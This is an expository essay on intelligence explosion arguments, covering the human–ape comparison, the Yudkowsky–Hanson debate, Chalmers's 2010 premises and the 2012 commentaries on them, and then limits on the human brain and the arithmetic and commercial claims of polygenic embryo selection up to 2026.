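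Henrich argues more broadly that individual cleverness explains little of what people achieve. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich treat a society as a network of minds in which new ideas arise from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of old ideas. A larger, better-connected population that copies more accurately should then produce more inventions, even if no individual gets smarter. Modern-looking humans lived for some 300,000 years without cities or writing, so a brain like ours was not enough to produce either.

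### Where the capacity for culture came from

Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised among people do not acquire it. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, a bonobo, a species as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Kanzi learned to communicate with symbols by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. This was impressive, but it did not lead to anything like science. Something in the human brain makes the difference, and it evolved in the same short period as everything else that separates humans from chimpanzees and bonobos.

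Hanson replied that most animals, even clever ones, refuse to take orders. This may explain why people don't employ chimpanzees in laboratories, but it does little to explain why chimpanzees make no discoveries of their own. He was more persuasive when he added that people with low IQs can't work at the top of science either, though nobody supposes they lack a special structure in the brain. That makes the difference one of degree, but in arguing this way he also conceded that modest differences of degree can have large effects.

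In *Harari vs. Henrich*, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that several complex human abilities are very unlikely to have evolved separately and from scratch within a few million years. He favours the explanation that a small "tweak" changed a system other primates already had. Infants and apes, for example, share two ways of judging number: they can tell one, two and three apart at a glance, and they can tell many from few.

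A small tweak could have been enough if it made copying more reliable. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*. Counting the inventor, the skill then passes through 1/(1 − *q*) people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 90% accuracy that is 10 people, at 95% it is 20 and at 99% it is 100. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses the step from 90% to 95% to suggest how a gradual rise in ability could make culture abruptly more useful. The formula ignores that people can learn from several others and correct mistakes, but the number of people reached does rise steeply as copying nears perfection.

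On this account, a small biological change had an enormous effect because culture amplified it. Both debaters can cite this as support, but they differ on whether anything similar could happen again. If the big gain came from crossing a threshold into cumulative culture, a smarter successor cannot cross it again.

Yudkowsky set out this objection and then disputed it. He suggested that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and badly, while AIs could copy whole abilities directly into one another. Going from no accumulation to a little may be worth far more than going from a little to a lot, but the printing press came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought greater returns than either. He also thought it implausible that so young a species had already passed every important threshold, and pointed to abilities humans lack, such as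 rewriting their own mental code or expanding onto new hardware.

### Exceptional ability within one species

Differences among people provide a second test, in which culture and basic brain design vary much less. Yudkowsky used genetics to explain why healthy people all share the same complex mental machinery. If a mechanism needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, all ten will occur together in only one person in 1,024, too rarely for selection to favour the whole mechanism. Complex mechanisms therefore spread through a species piece by piece, and people differ mostly in fine tuning.

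Brain size explains little of the variation in human intelligence. It correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, and some of that correlation may come from childhood nutrition or disease. Some healthy people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent. John von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice the average, but nothing suggests that his brain was twice the average size. Yudkowsky concluded that other factors can greatly raise scientific productivity without much more brain tissue.

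The best data on people at the top of the ability range come from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski later ran it at Vanderbilt University. The researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for university applicants several years older. Ordinary school tests can't separate the top 1% from the top 0.01%, because both groups get nearly everything right. The SAT was hard enough to separate them, and the researchers then followed the children for decades.

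Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) examined the patents and scientific publications of 1,586 of these children more than 25 years later. Those with higher early maths scores were more likely to have at least one patent or publication. This held even among people with the same highest degree, so the advantage did not come only from better scorers getting into doctoral programmes. Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By the age of 38, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of American adults.

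The results show no sign of a plateau within the range studied, which counts against the popular idea that ability stops mattering above a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120. The children's scores, from a couple of hours of testing, predicted differences 25 years later.

But the results don't show increasing returns to intelligence. Patents, professorships and places in leading journals are won partly through competition, so a slight edge can decide who gets them without adding much to what the world discovers. Children with high early scores may also get more encouragement and better teaching. And because intelligence has no agreed unit, nobody can say whether a given gain adds more at the top than in the middle. Even in the highest group, most people had successful professional careers but did not transform their fields, and the study did not measure anyone's ability to design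 a better mind.

### From apes to a step beyond humans

Yudkowsky's argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on a difference between evolution and self-improving AI. Natural selection improved hominid brains, but smarter brains did not make selection more effective. A self-improving AI would apply its growing intelligence to improving itself. He compared this with reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. If steady outside pressure produced roughly steady gains in intelligence, pressure that grew with intelligence should produce accelerating gains.

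The comparison assumes that the AI's own efforts are strong enough to matter. Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s and early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, made some improvements and then ran out of useful ones. Yudkowsky expected most self-improving systems either to stall as Eurisko did or to take off, with only a narrow range in between. Hanson interpreted Eurisko differently. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that the program lacked knowledge, and then spent years building a huge store of common-sense facts.

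Another gap is that what was easy for evolution may not be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky argued that engineers should generally have less trouble, since they can plan ahead. Evolution, for example, has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-formed one is useless. He said he would be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and another ninety to match modern humans, but he could not rule it out.

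Humans may also be the product of luck. Intelligent observers find themselves only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't show that this was likely. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes far longer than that on average, the few who succeed will tend to have spent similar times on each lock, even if some locks were much harder than others. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The last few million years are too short to fit that pattern, so the step from *Australopithecus* to humans was probably not very improbable, although earlier steps may have been.

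The ape comparison therefore shows that large gains in what a species can do have not always required exponentially larger brains, and that increasing intelligence did not become steeply harder just below the human level. It would be odd for a barrier to lie exactly where one species of ape happened to stop, especially since its brain may have stopped growing more because of childbirth and energy needs than because of any limit on thinking. But humans are the only example, and the evolutionary record has no evidence about what happens above their level.

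The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is also a poor guide to speed. Brains took millions of years to change, and culture took hundreds of thousands more to produce industry. An AI would not have to repeat either delay, but if it learns from human writing, it also starts with the accumulated knowledge that gave humans most of their lead over chimpanzees. Any further leap would have to come from something else, such as better thinking or faster sharing among copies. Most importantly, the comparison shows that a better mind can achieve far more, but it doesn't show that minds can build better minds, as Good's loop requires, because human minds evolved and were not designed by other minds.

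## Chalmers's argument that better designers design better designers (2010–2012)

In a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers wrote out the steps missing from Good's argument. He divided the argument into separate premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He did not claim to prove that an intelligence explosion will happen.

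Chalmers distinguishes three levels of AI. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Every line of the argument carries the condition that no "defeater" intervenes:

1. Human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
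3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He avoided defining it as anything that prevents superintelligence, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

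### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise. He supports it mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its owner's approximate patterns of behaviour. The brain, like other organs, appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. A detailed enough simulation of its physics should therefore behave as the brain does, and he sees no limit to progress in building one.

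For this argument, Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so he could set aside the objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that a simulated brain might have no mind. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose had objected that no computer can match human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that the premise does not require a computer, since engineers could build a machine that used the same processes. He could not rule out that something nonphysical steers the brain, but he saw little evidence for it.

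Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. This argument is weaker, because we would find that intelligence had evolved here even if that took great luck. In a 2012 commentary, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom thought that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses partly answered this objection. Chalmers agreed, but decided in his reply to the commentaries that evolution should play only a secondary role.

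The second premise, the extension premise, takes AI from the intelligence of an average person to beyond that of the most intelligent person. It holds if the method that produced the AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar problem, because making an accurate simulation more accurate only reproduces the same person more faithfully. Chalmers expected emulations to help in other ways, for example by running fast or by showing scientists how thinking works.

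Engineers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a system of artificial evolution. Chalmers thought that if AI is possible, learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce it. Machine learning produced the AI systems of 2026, and developers have repeatedly extended it with more computing power and better algorithms. To reject the extension premise, a critic would have to say that intelligence, or the human ability to create it, stops at about the human level, and either would be a strange coincidence.

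### The proportionality thesis and the induction

The third premise, the amplification premise, requires a much larger increase in intelligence, which a single improvement will not provide. Chalmers therefore used mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a whole sequence by proving it for the first case and showing that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next.

Call the first AI+ AI₁, and its creator AI₀. Let δ be the gain in intelligence from AI₀ to AI₁. The argument then runs as follows:

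- AI₀ created AI₁, so AI₀ can create systems at least as intelligent as AI₁.
- AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ. By the proportionality thesis, its design capacity is also greater by at least δ.
- So AI₁ can create AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ.
- The same reasoning takes AI₂ to AI₃, and so on.

If every generation uses its capacity, enough of these steps lead to AI++.

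In practice AI₀ is a whole profession, but AI+ only has to be more intelligent than any one human. AI₁ could be more intelligent than each engineer who worked on it and still be a worse designer than all of them together, in which case the induction never starts. Running many copies of AI₁ might close that gap, but Chalmers's argument does not include them.

Adding the same fixed amount many times might still not produce superintelligence. Chalmers therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the levels are 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on, as multiples of human intelligence. Intelligence doubles in just over seven generations and passes 100 times the human level in the forty-ninth. The thesis needs to hold only for that many generations of one type of system.

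Chalmers's argument requires each generation's gain to stay above some minimum. In his example of gains that halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off about 21% above the start. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said, but none is superintelligent. Intelligence can still grow without limit if the gains shrink more slowly. This happens if the gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), although intelligence then takes about 620 generations to double.

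A simple formula shows how sensitive the outcome is. Suppose that a designer of intelligence *I*, with *I* = 1 for the first designer, can create a system of intelligence

D = 1.1 × *I*ᵃ

The exponent *a* is roughly the percentage by which design capacity rises when intelligence rises by 1%. The proportionality thesis requires it to be at least 1. Chalmers's shrinking gains correspond almost exactly to *a* = 0.5, where design capacity grows with the square root of intelligence.

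| *a* | Generations to pass 2 times the start | Generations to pass 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 13 | never | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 66 | about 13,800 |
| 1 | 8 | 49 | none |
| 1.1 | 6 | 19 | none |

An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require strict proportionality. A value of 0.99 for *a* would be enough but 0.9 would not, and the 2010 argument isn't precise enough to distinguish between them. The size of the first step also matters. If the first designers could double intelligence instead of raising it by 10%, the limit at *a* = 0.9 would be 1,024 instead of 2.6.

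Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Systems that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one scale gain 100% at each step, as the thesis requires. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the thesis fails because the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers responds by accepting only scales that fit ordinary judgements about intelligence, so that the conclusion describes something far beyond people. This is reasonable, but we can't distinguish 0.9 from 0.99 by ordinary judgement either.

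The induction leaves open how long each generation takes. To argue that progress would be fast, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. His most extreme illustration adds a 10% gain in intelligence to each doubling in Yudkowsky's four-year series of speed doublings. After twenty generations, the machines would be a million times faster but less than seven times as intelligent, so most of the effect comes from speed. Chalmers does not expect this to continue indefinitely, because physics sets limits, but he doubts that human thinking is close to them.

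### The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Some researchers deny that intelligence is one thing, and even if it is in humans, it may not be in machines. Chalmers restated the argument so that it relies only on specific capacities that people can compare between systems.

Let G be one such capacity, for instance programming ability. Let G′ be the capacity to create systems with G, measured by the highest level of G that a designer can build. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans, if two conditions hold:

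- Humans can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
- Among the systems that descend from that first one, more G brings at least proportionately more G′. A system with twice as much G as another, for example, has at least twice as much G′.

The second condition restates the proportionality thesis for a single capacity, G, instead of for intelligence as a whole. By the same induction, G grows by at least a fixed ratio in each generation.

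People mostly care about programming ability because of what else it might bring, so the argument needs a second capacity, H, such as some kind of reasoning. G loosely tracks H if a high enough level of G comes with any given level of H, however high. Since G grows without limit, H must then do so too. Chalmers gives the example of a hundredfold rise in H that requires a thousandfold rise in G. At 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if a hundredfold rise in G were enough.

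Chalmers concludes that H will "explode" along with G, but loose tracking does not guarantee an explosion in the usual sense. Suppose that H grows with the logarithm of G, so that every tenfold rise in G adds one point to H. If G grows by 10% per generation, each point takes about 24 generations. H would rise without limit, but at a steady pace, while G grew exponentially. An explosion in programming ability might then bring only slow progress in a field such as medicine.

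One advantage of loose tracking is that the designers do not need to have H themselves. In Chalmers's example, great design ability is more likely to help a machine create happy machines than to make it happy itself. The happy machines could be outside the line of designers and design nothing.

### Chalmers's classification of obstacles

Chalmers sorts the ways an intelligence explosion could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. He thinks opponents should say which kind they have in mind.

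A structural obstacle means that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. One possibility is that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently. Another is that higher levels exist but humans can't create anything above their own, so the process never starts. Chalmers answers this with his arguments for the first two premises.

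Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously than any other structural obstacle. He suspects that returns are more likely to increase, because a 10% gain in relevant abilities could bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing's design ability was only fairly slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This example has the same problem as the comparison between apes and humans. Turing had years of training and built on other people's mathematics, and a computer of the 1940s was not a mind. The example shows that a small difference between designers can produce a large difference in what they make, but not that the product will be proportionately more intelligent, which the thesis requires.

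Improvement by small steps could also get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes a design worse even though much better designs exist. Chalmers considers this unlikely, because minds can vary in so many ways that some small change will usually be an improvement. A designer can also go straight to a very different design that looks promising, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". Evolution cannot do this, so an engineer may be able to make progress where evolution would stall.

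Under the second kind of obstacle, some capacity would amplify itself but would not correlate with anything people care about. For example, machines might keep getting better at programming without getting better at solving social problems or waging war. Chalmers leaves open how strong these correlations are, but he expects enough of them to make any intelligence explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles are defeaters that leave an existing capacity unused. Some come from circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of energy or money. Others come from motives, as when people lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, or when AI+ systems decide that creating successors is against their interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to prevent an explosion, though he doubts that a ban could last forever. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at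 the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first. A single AI+ that wanted to create something greater could be enough to restart the process, but other AI+ systems that already existed might stop it.

Counting resource limits as defeaters makes Chalmers's argument easier to defend but less useful for prediction. Suppose a machine knows how to design its successor but cannot get the chips to train it. Chalmers admits that this could count either as lacking the capacity or as being unable to use it, and says the difference will not matter much. But if the machine has the capacity and cannot use it, the chip shortage is a defeater, and his conclusion only concerns what happens without defeaters. The conclusion would therefore remain true even if the shortage prevented superintelligence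 for good.

### The 2012 exchange

In 2012 the journal published 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen supported the idea or were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that the induction was unsound, because a series of exponentially shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had missed the definition of AIₙ₊₁, which must exceed its maker by at least δ, so smaller increases don't count as steps in the series. That answers the formal point, but it doesn't show that increases of at least δ will occur. If real machines follow McDermott's series, which is the same as the 10%, 5%, 2.5% example, the induction stops when a machine can't create a successor that meets the definition.

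McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument requires extending a method only once, and only a little, to get from human-level AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. He added that even if intelligence were near its limit, speed and numbers could produce something very like AI++. A group of AI+ systems might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, a speed-up of about 160 million times. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have built those in a second.

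Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, based his objection on the theory of computation. No ordinary computer, however fast, can solve certain well-defined problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that goes beyond this limit, so AI can never lead to AI++. He also held that humans already exceed the limit, which would make even human-level AI impossible.

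Chalmers replies that Bringsjord's limit on computation reveals little about intelligence in the ordinary sense, whether or not human brains exceed it. If human brains do nothing that a computer could not, then mice, apes and Einstein all fall on the same side of the limit. There is no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that range, and AI++ would not have to cross the limit to surpass him. If human brains do go beyond ordinary computation, then some natural process makes this possible, and engineers could use that process in a machine.

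Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be worth arguing for. IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and human culture was growing more capable as well. He argued that these trends would eventually lead to AI++ even without machines designing machines. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might match AI+ but would fall far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. Culture has perhaps produced a gain of that size, but over 100,000 years, and Chalmers saw no argument for expecting another within a few centuries.

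Hanson had reason to expect faster growth, because growth had already sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. According to *Introduction*, the guest editor's summary of the commentaries (Awret, 2012), Hanson thought the relevant quantity was what a whole civilisation can do, whereas Chalmers was comparing individual minds. Hanson's measure is better for questions about curing diseases or ending poverty. But past growth is only indirect evidence for the claim that machines will design better machines, because human designers produced all of it.

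The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably already arisen, and people are probably living in a simulation it created. The simulation's creators would then destroy the simulated people before they became a threat. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and so pose little danger to their creators. In any case, such destruction would be a defeater, which Chalmers's conclusion already allows for.

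Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, otherwise treated Chalmers's paper as "a mystery story of sorts". Chalmers took this to mean that the paper was really about his views on consciousness, and called this a misreading because those views play only a marginal role in it.

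Dennett made a stronger case in a public debate with Chalmers, published as a transcript (Brockman, 2019, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*). He said that conscious AI is possible in principle, but that many possible things, such as a bridge across the Atlantic, will never exist because they are not worth the trouble. He argued that people should build intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues. In Chalmers's classification, this is a motivational defeater. Chalmers doubted that people would stop at tools, since companies and armies have strong incentives to let machines act on their own advice.

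### Which premise carries the weight

The equivalence premise assumes only that a machine will match an average person at some point in the coming centuries, and the extension premise assumes only that the method that achieved this can be improved once more. The amplification premise is stronger. It assumes that designers that do not yet exist will make dozens of gains in a row, none of them below a fixed minimum. A critic can accept the first two premises, and so expect machines somewhat more intelligent than any human, without accepting that an intelligence explosion will follow.

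Chalmers largely agreed. In his 2012 reply he wrote that the success of his argument may depend mostly on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. At least one, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, seems to have touched on it. Awret reports that Aleksander expected diminishing returns in design capacity and thought it much harder than Chalmers supposed to build a machine that designs as well as its makers. Chalmers did not answer this point, but he answered two others. To the objection that human-level AI is far off, he replied that the state of AI at the time cast little doubt on human-level AI within centuries. To the objection that designing a mind greater than one's own requires complete self-knowledge, he replied that machine learning can succeed without copying human thought. Thorstad later argued in *Against the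 singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's defence fails to overcome the case for scepticism about growth.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered the best test of the thesis in the exchange. A superteacher is someone whom existing teachers have taught to teach better than any of them. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, who could produce better ones still, resulting in a "teaching explosion". This argument has the same form as Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion to happen.

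Chalmers thinks the same argument applied to teachers fails in two places. Teachers may not know how to produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Because the pupils' brains have limits, returns would probably diminish even if the first few generations improved. A machine designer, unlike a teacher, can change the system that does the learning. This makes proportionality more plausible for machines than for teachers, though it does not establish that *a* is close to 1. It also suggests that people would have to change their brains as well as their education to take part in a similar process.

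## Enhancing people: brain limits, embryo selection and brain interfaces (2009–2026)

The main proposals for changing people's brains are drugs, choosing or editing embryos, and connecting brains to computers. All start from an organ that natural selection has shaped for hundreds of millions of years.

### What holds brains back

The brain uses 20% of the body's energy but makes up only about 2% of its mass. In newborns it uses about 60%, according to Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* finds good support, for apes and humans, for the view that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide early in her child's development. Birth also limits brain size, because hips suited to walking upright leave a narrow passage for a baby's head.

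These costs may explain why our ancestors' brains stopped growing, but they are a poor guide to how large a brain could get. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) argues that the heart and blood vessels could evolve to feed and cool a bigger brain, and that heat and energy alone would probably not stop its growth until it was at least ten times its present size. Hofman doesn't think birth sets the limit either, since much of the brain's growth can happen afterwards, and he sees wiring as the main constraint.

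If every unit in a network connects to every other, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred. Brains avoid this growth by connecting mostly nearby cells, so in a larger brain each cell communicates directly with a smaller fraction of the others. Even so, white matter, which carries the long-distance connections, takes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Hofman's model predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³, a little over twice the human size. Signals in such a brain would also have further to travel. Thicker, better-insulated fibres carry signals faster but need more room, which increases the distances.

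Hofman extended these trends to hypothetical larger brains. As the model brain grows, the outer layer and its cabling take up a growing share of the volume. The space left for other parts, such as the cerebellum and brain stem, peaks when the whole brain reaches about 3,500 cm³ and falls to nothing at about 8,750 cm³. He takes the peak as the point of maximum processing capacity. He also reports a separate model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues. In that model, the human brain has 20–30% less processing power than the best possible brain of its type, which would be about twice as large. On those figures, enlarging the human brain to the optimal size would add only 25–43% to its processing power.

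Hofman concludes that human evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", which is more than his evidence supports. The volume of the brain's lower parts is an indirect measure of intelligence. Elephants and sperm whales have brains larger than 3,500 cm³, so the curves describe primates, not nervous tissue in general. And brain size explains only a small part of the differences in intelligence among people. If Hofman is right, there is a limit to how much people could gain from bigger brains, but his conclusion leaves open how much they could gain from better wiring or healthier cells in a brain of the same size.

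Improving one mental ability can also make another worse. Attention is an example, because a person has to decide when to leave one task for the next. Suppose that the value of the work done on a task after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so that most of it comes early, and that each switch takes five seconds. Output is highest for someone who switches after about 2.9 seconds. Switching after one second yields 72% of that output, and switching after ten seconds yields 64%. A drug that lengthens attention would help the person who switches after one second and harm the person who switches after ten.

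In some trials, drugs meant to improve thinking have helped only weaker performers. The wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs in one experiment, and in another, amphetamines helped weak performers on a word puzzle but made strong ones worse. Memory, too, may help only up to a point. Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, could remember almost anything but had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. This is a single, unusual case, but it fits the idea that thinking in general terms depends on discarding detail.

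### When evolution's design can be improved

Bostrom and Sandberg turned this kind of worry into a test. They say anyone who proposes an enhancement should first explain why people have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

Our ancestors were often short of food, so a brain that burned more energy or took longer to grow was a serious risk. In rich countries food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads, so such a brain might now carry little risk. The demands on attention have changed too. A hunter-gatherer had to notice a predator at the edge of his vision, but someone reading a contract would do better to ignore their surroundings.

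People may also want something that natural selection does not reward. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and by that standard contraception is a defect. Greater mathematical ability might improve someone's life without bringing extra children. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if nobody can say how an enhancement would have reduced the number of descendants, it probably has an effect nobody has understood.

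The remaining possibility is that evolution couldn't reach the solution. For example, no cell can make a silicon chip. Some improvements are harmful at every intermediate stage, so evolution can't reach them in small steps. Others have not had time to spread, because a mutation with a small advantage takes thousands of generations to do so.

Passing the test removes only one reason to expect an enhancement to fail, but the test still helps rank proposals. A pill that raises the level of some natural brain chemical does badly, because bodies could easily have evolved to make more of that chemical. Choosing embryos with fewer slightly harmful mutations does better. New mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection is slow to remove those with tiny effects, so everyone carries many of them.

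### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors must choose which to transfer to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many thousands of genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of large numbers of people. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score, without altering its DNA.

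The expected gain, compared with choosing at random among the same couple's embryos, is

gain in IQ points = E(*n*) × 15 × √(*v*/2)

Here E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and *v* is the share of the population's variance in intelligence that the score captures. The 2 is there because only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so only half of *v* is available to choose from.

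With *v* = 0.5 and ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.5, or about 11.5 points. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives this figure for a very good predictor, which did not exist at the time. The table shows how the gain depends on the number of embryos and the quality of the score.

| Share of variance captured (*v*) | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
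|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Both factors have diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a hundred increases the gain by about 63%, and a tenfold increase in *v* roughly triples it. Couples rarely get even ten usable embryos. Some embryos also fail after transfer, and the couple then has to use the next best. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain from ten embryos falls by about a quarter.

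### Predictors and commercial claims up to 2026

Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues made the first careful estimate of the gain using real scores in 2019, in a paper whose title says that such screening "has limited utility". They put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 cm if parents selected for height. The formula gives the same IQ figure for five embryos and a score that captures 4% of the variance. The researchers also examined large families with grown children, and in most, the child with the highest height score was not the tallest.

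Since then, the scores have improved, and companies now sell them. But embryo selection depends on a score's accuracy within families, and a score that works well among strangers may work less well among siblings. For instance, parents who carry certain variants may also give their children richer homes with more books. The variants then predict the children's test results partly through the home, which is the same for every embryo a couple produces.

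*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, used a large study of siblings to set an upper bound on the IQ gain from embryo selection. Common variants accounted for about 14% of the variance in IQ within families, so even a perfect score built from them would gain only about 6 points when used to choose among ten embryos. The best published score captured 4.9% of the variance. Gwern's earlier *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had set the bound at 9 points, using an estimate from the general population that common variants accounted for 33% of the variance.

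*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported in 2025 that the company Herasight had begun selling a predictor that it said could add 6 to 9 IQ points. In 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, the company's score correlated with a reasoning test at 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families. Squaring the within-family figure gives *v* of about 0.13, and a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos. The test had only 13 questions, and people who took it twice got rather different results. Correcting for this noise raises the within-family correlation to 0.46 and the gain to about 7.4 points. The correction is reasonable because parents who want a cleverer child care about ability rather than luck on a short test. Outsiders can't rebuild the score because the company has kept its exact method secret, but a weaker score built from mostly public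 data also kept most of its accuracy within families.

A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, released a new model in September 2026. Its headline figure of 14.3 IQ points is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The highest-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average one is 7.2 points. The model reportedly explains about 19% of the variance within families, for which the formula gives 7.1 points, so the company's figure is consistent with the model's reported accuracy.

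Gusev and the companies therefore disagree by a point or two, much less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Gusev's bound would also rise if corrected for noisy tests in the same way. In late 2026, the technology seems able to offer couples of European ancestry a gain of 6 or 7 points at best. The gain is smaller for other couples because most people in the databases have European ancestors. Herasight's score kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and, in a small sample, 59% among East Asian Americans.

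Even if the estimated average gain is correct, no single family can count on it. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, so the standard deviation within a family is about 11 points. If selection adds 7 points on average, the chosen child still has about a one in four chance of scoring below the family's average. All of these figures come from models and from adults or older children. As Radar Digital notes, nobody has followed children born after this kind of selection to see whether the gain appears.

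A 7-point gain in IQ could matter more at the top of the range than in the middle. If everyone in a population gained 7 points, about four times as many people would exceed an IQ of 145, a level that about one person in 740 exceeds now. Scientific progress may depend heavily on such people. But if only one birth in forty came from selected embryos, the number above 145 would rise by only about 8%, after those children had grown up.

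Doctors' reluctance also limits the numbers. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that selecting for intelligence was outside its members' field. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, because the evidence did not show that it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided over the promises.

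### How far genes could take intelligence

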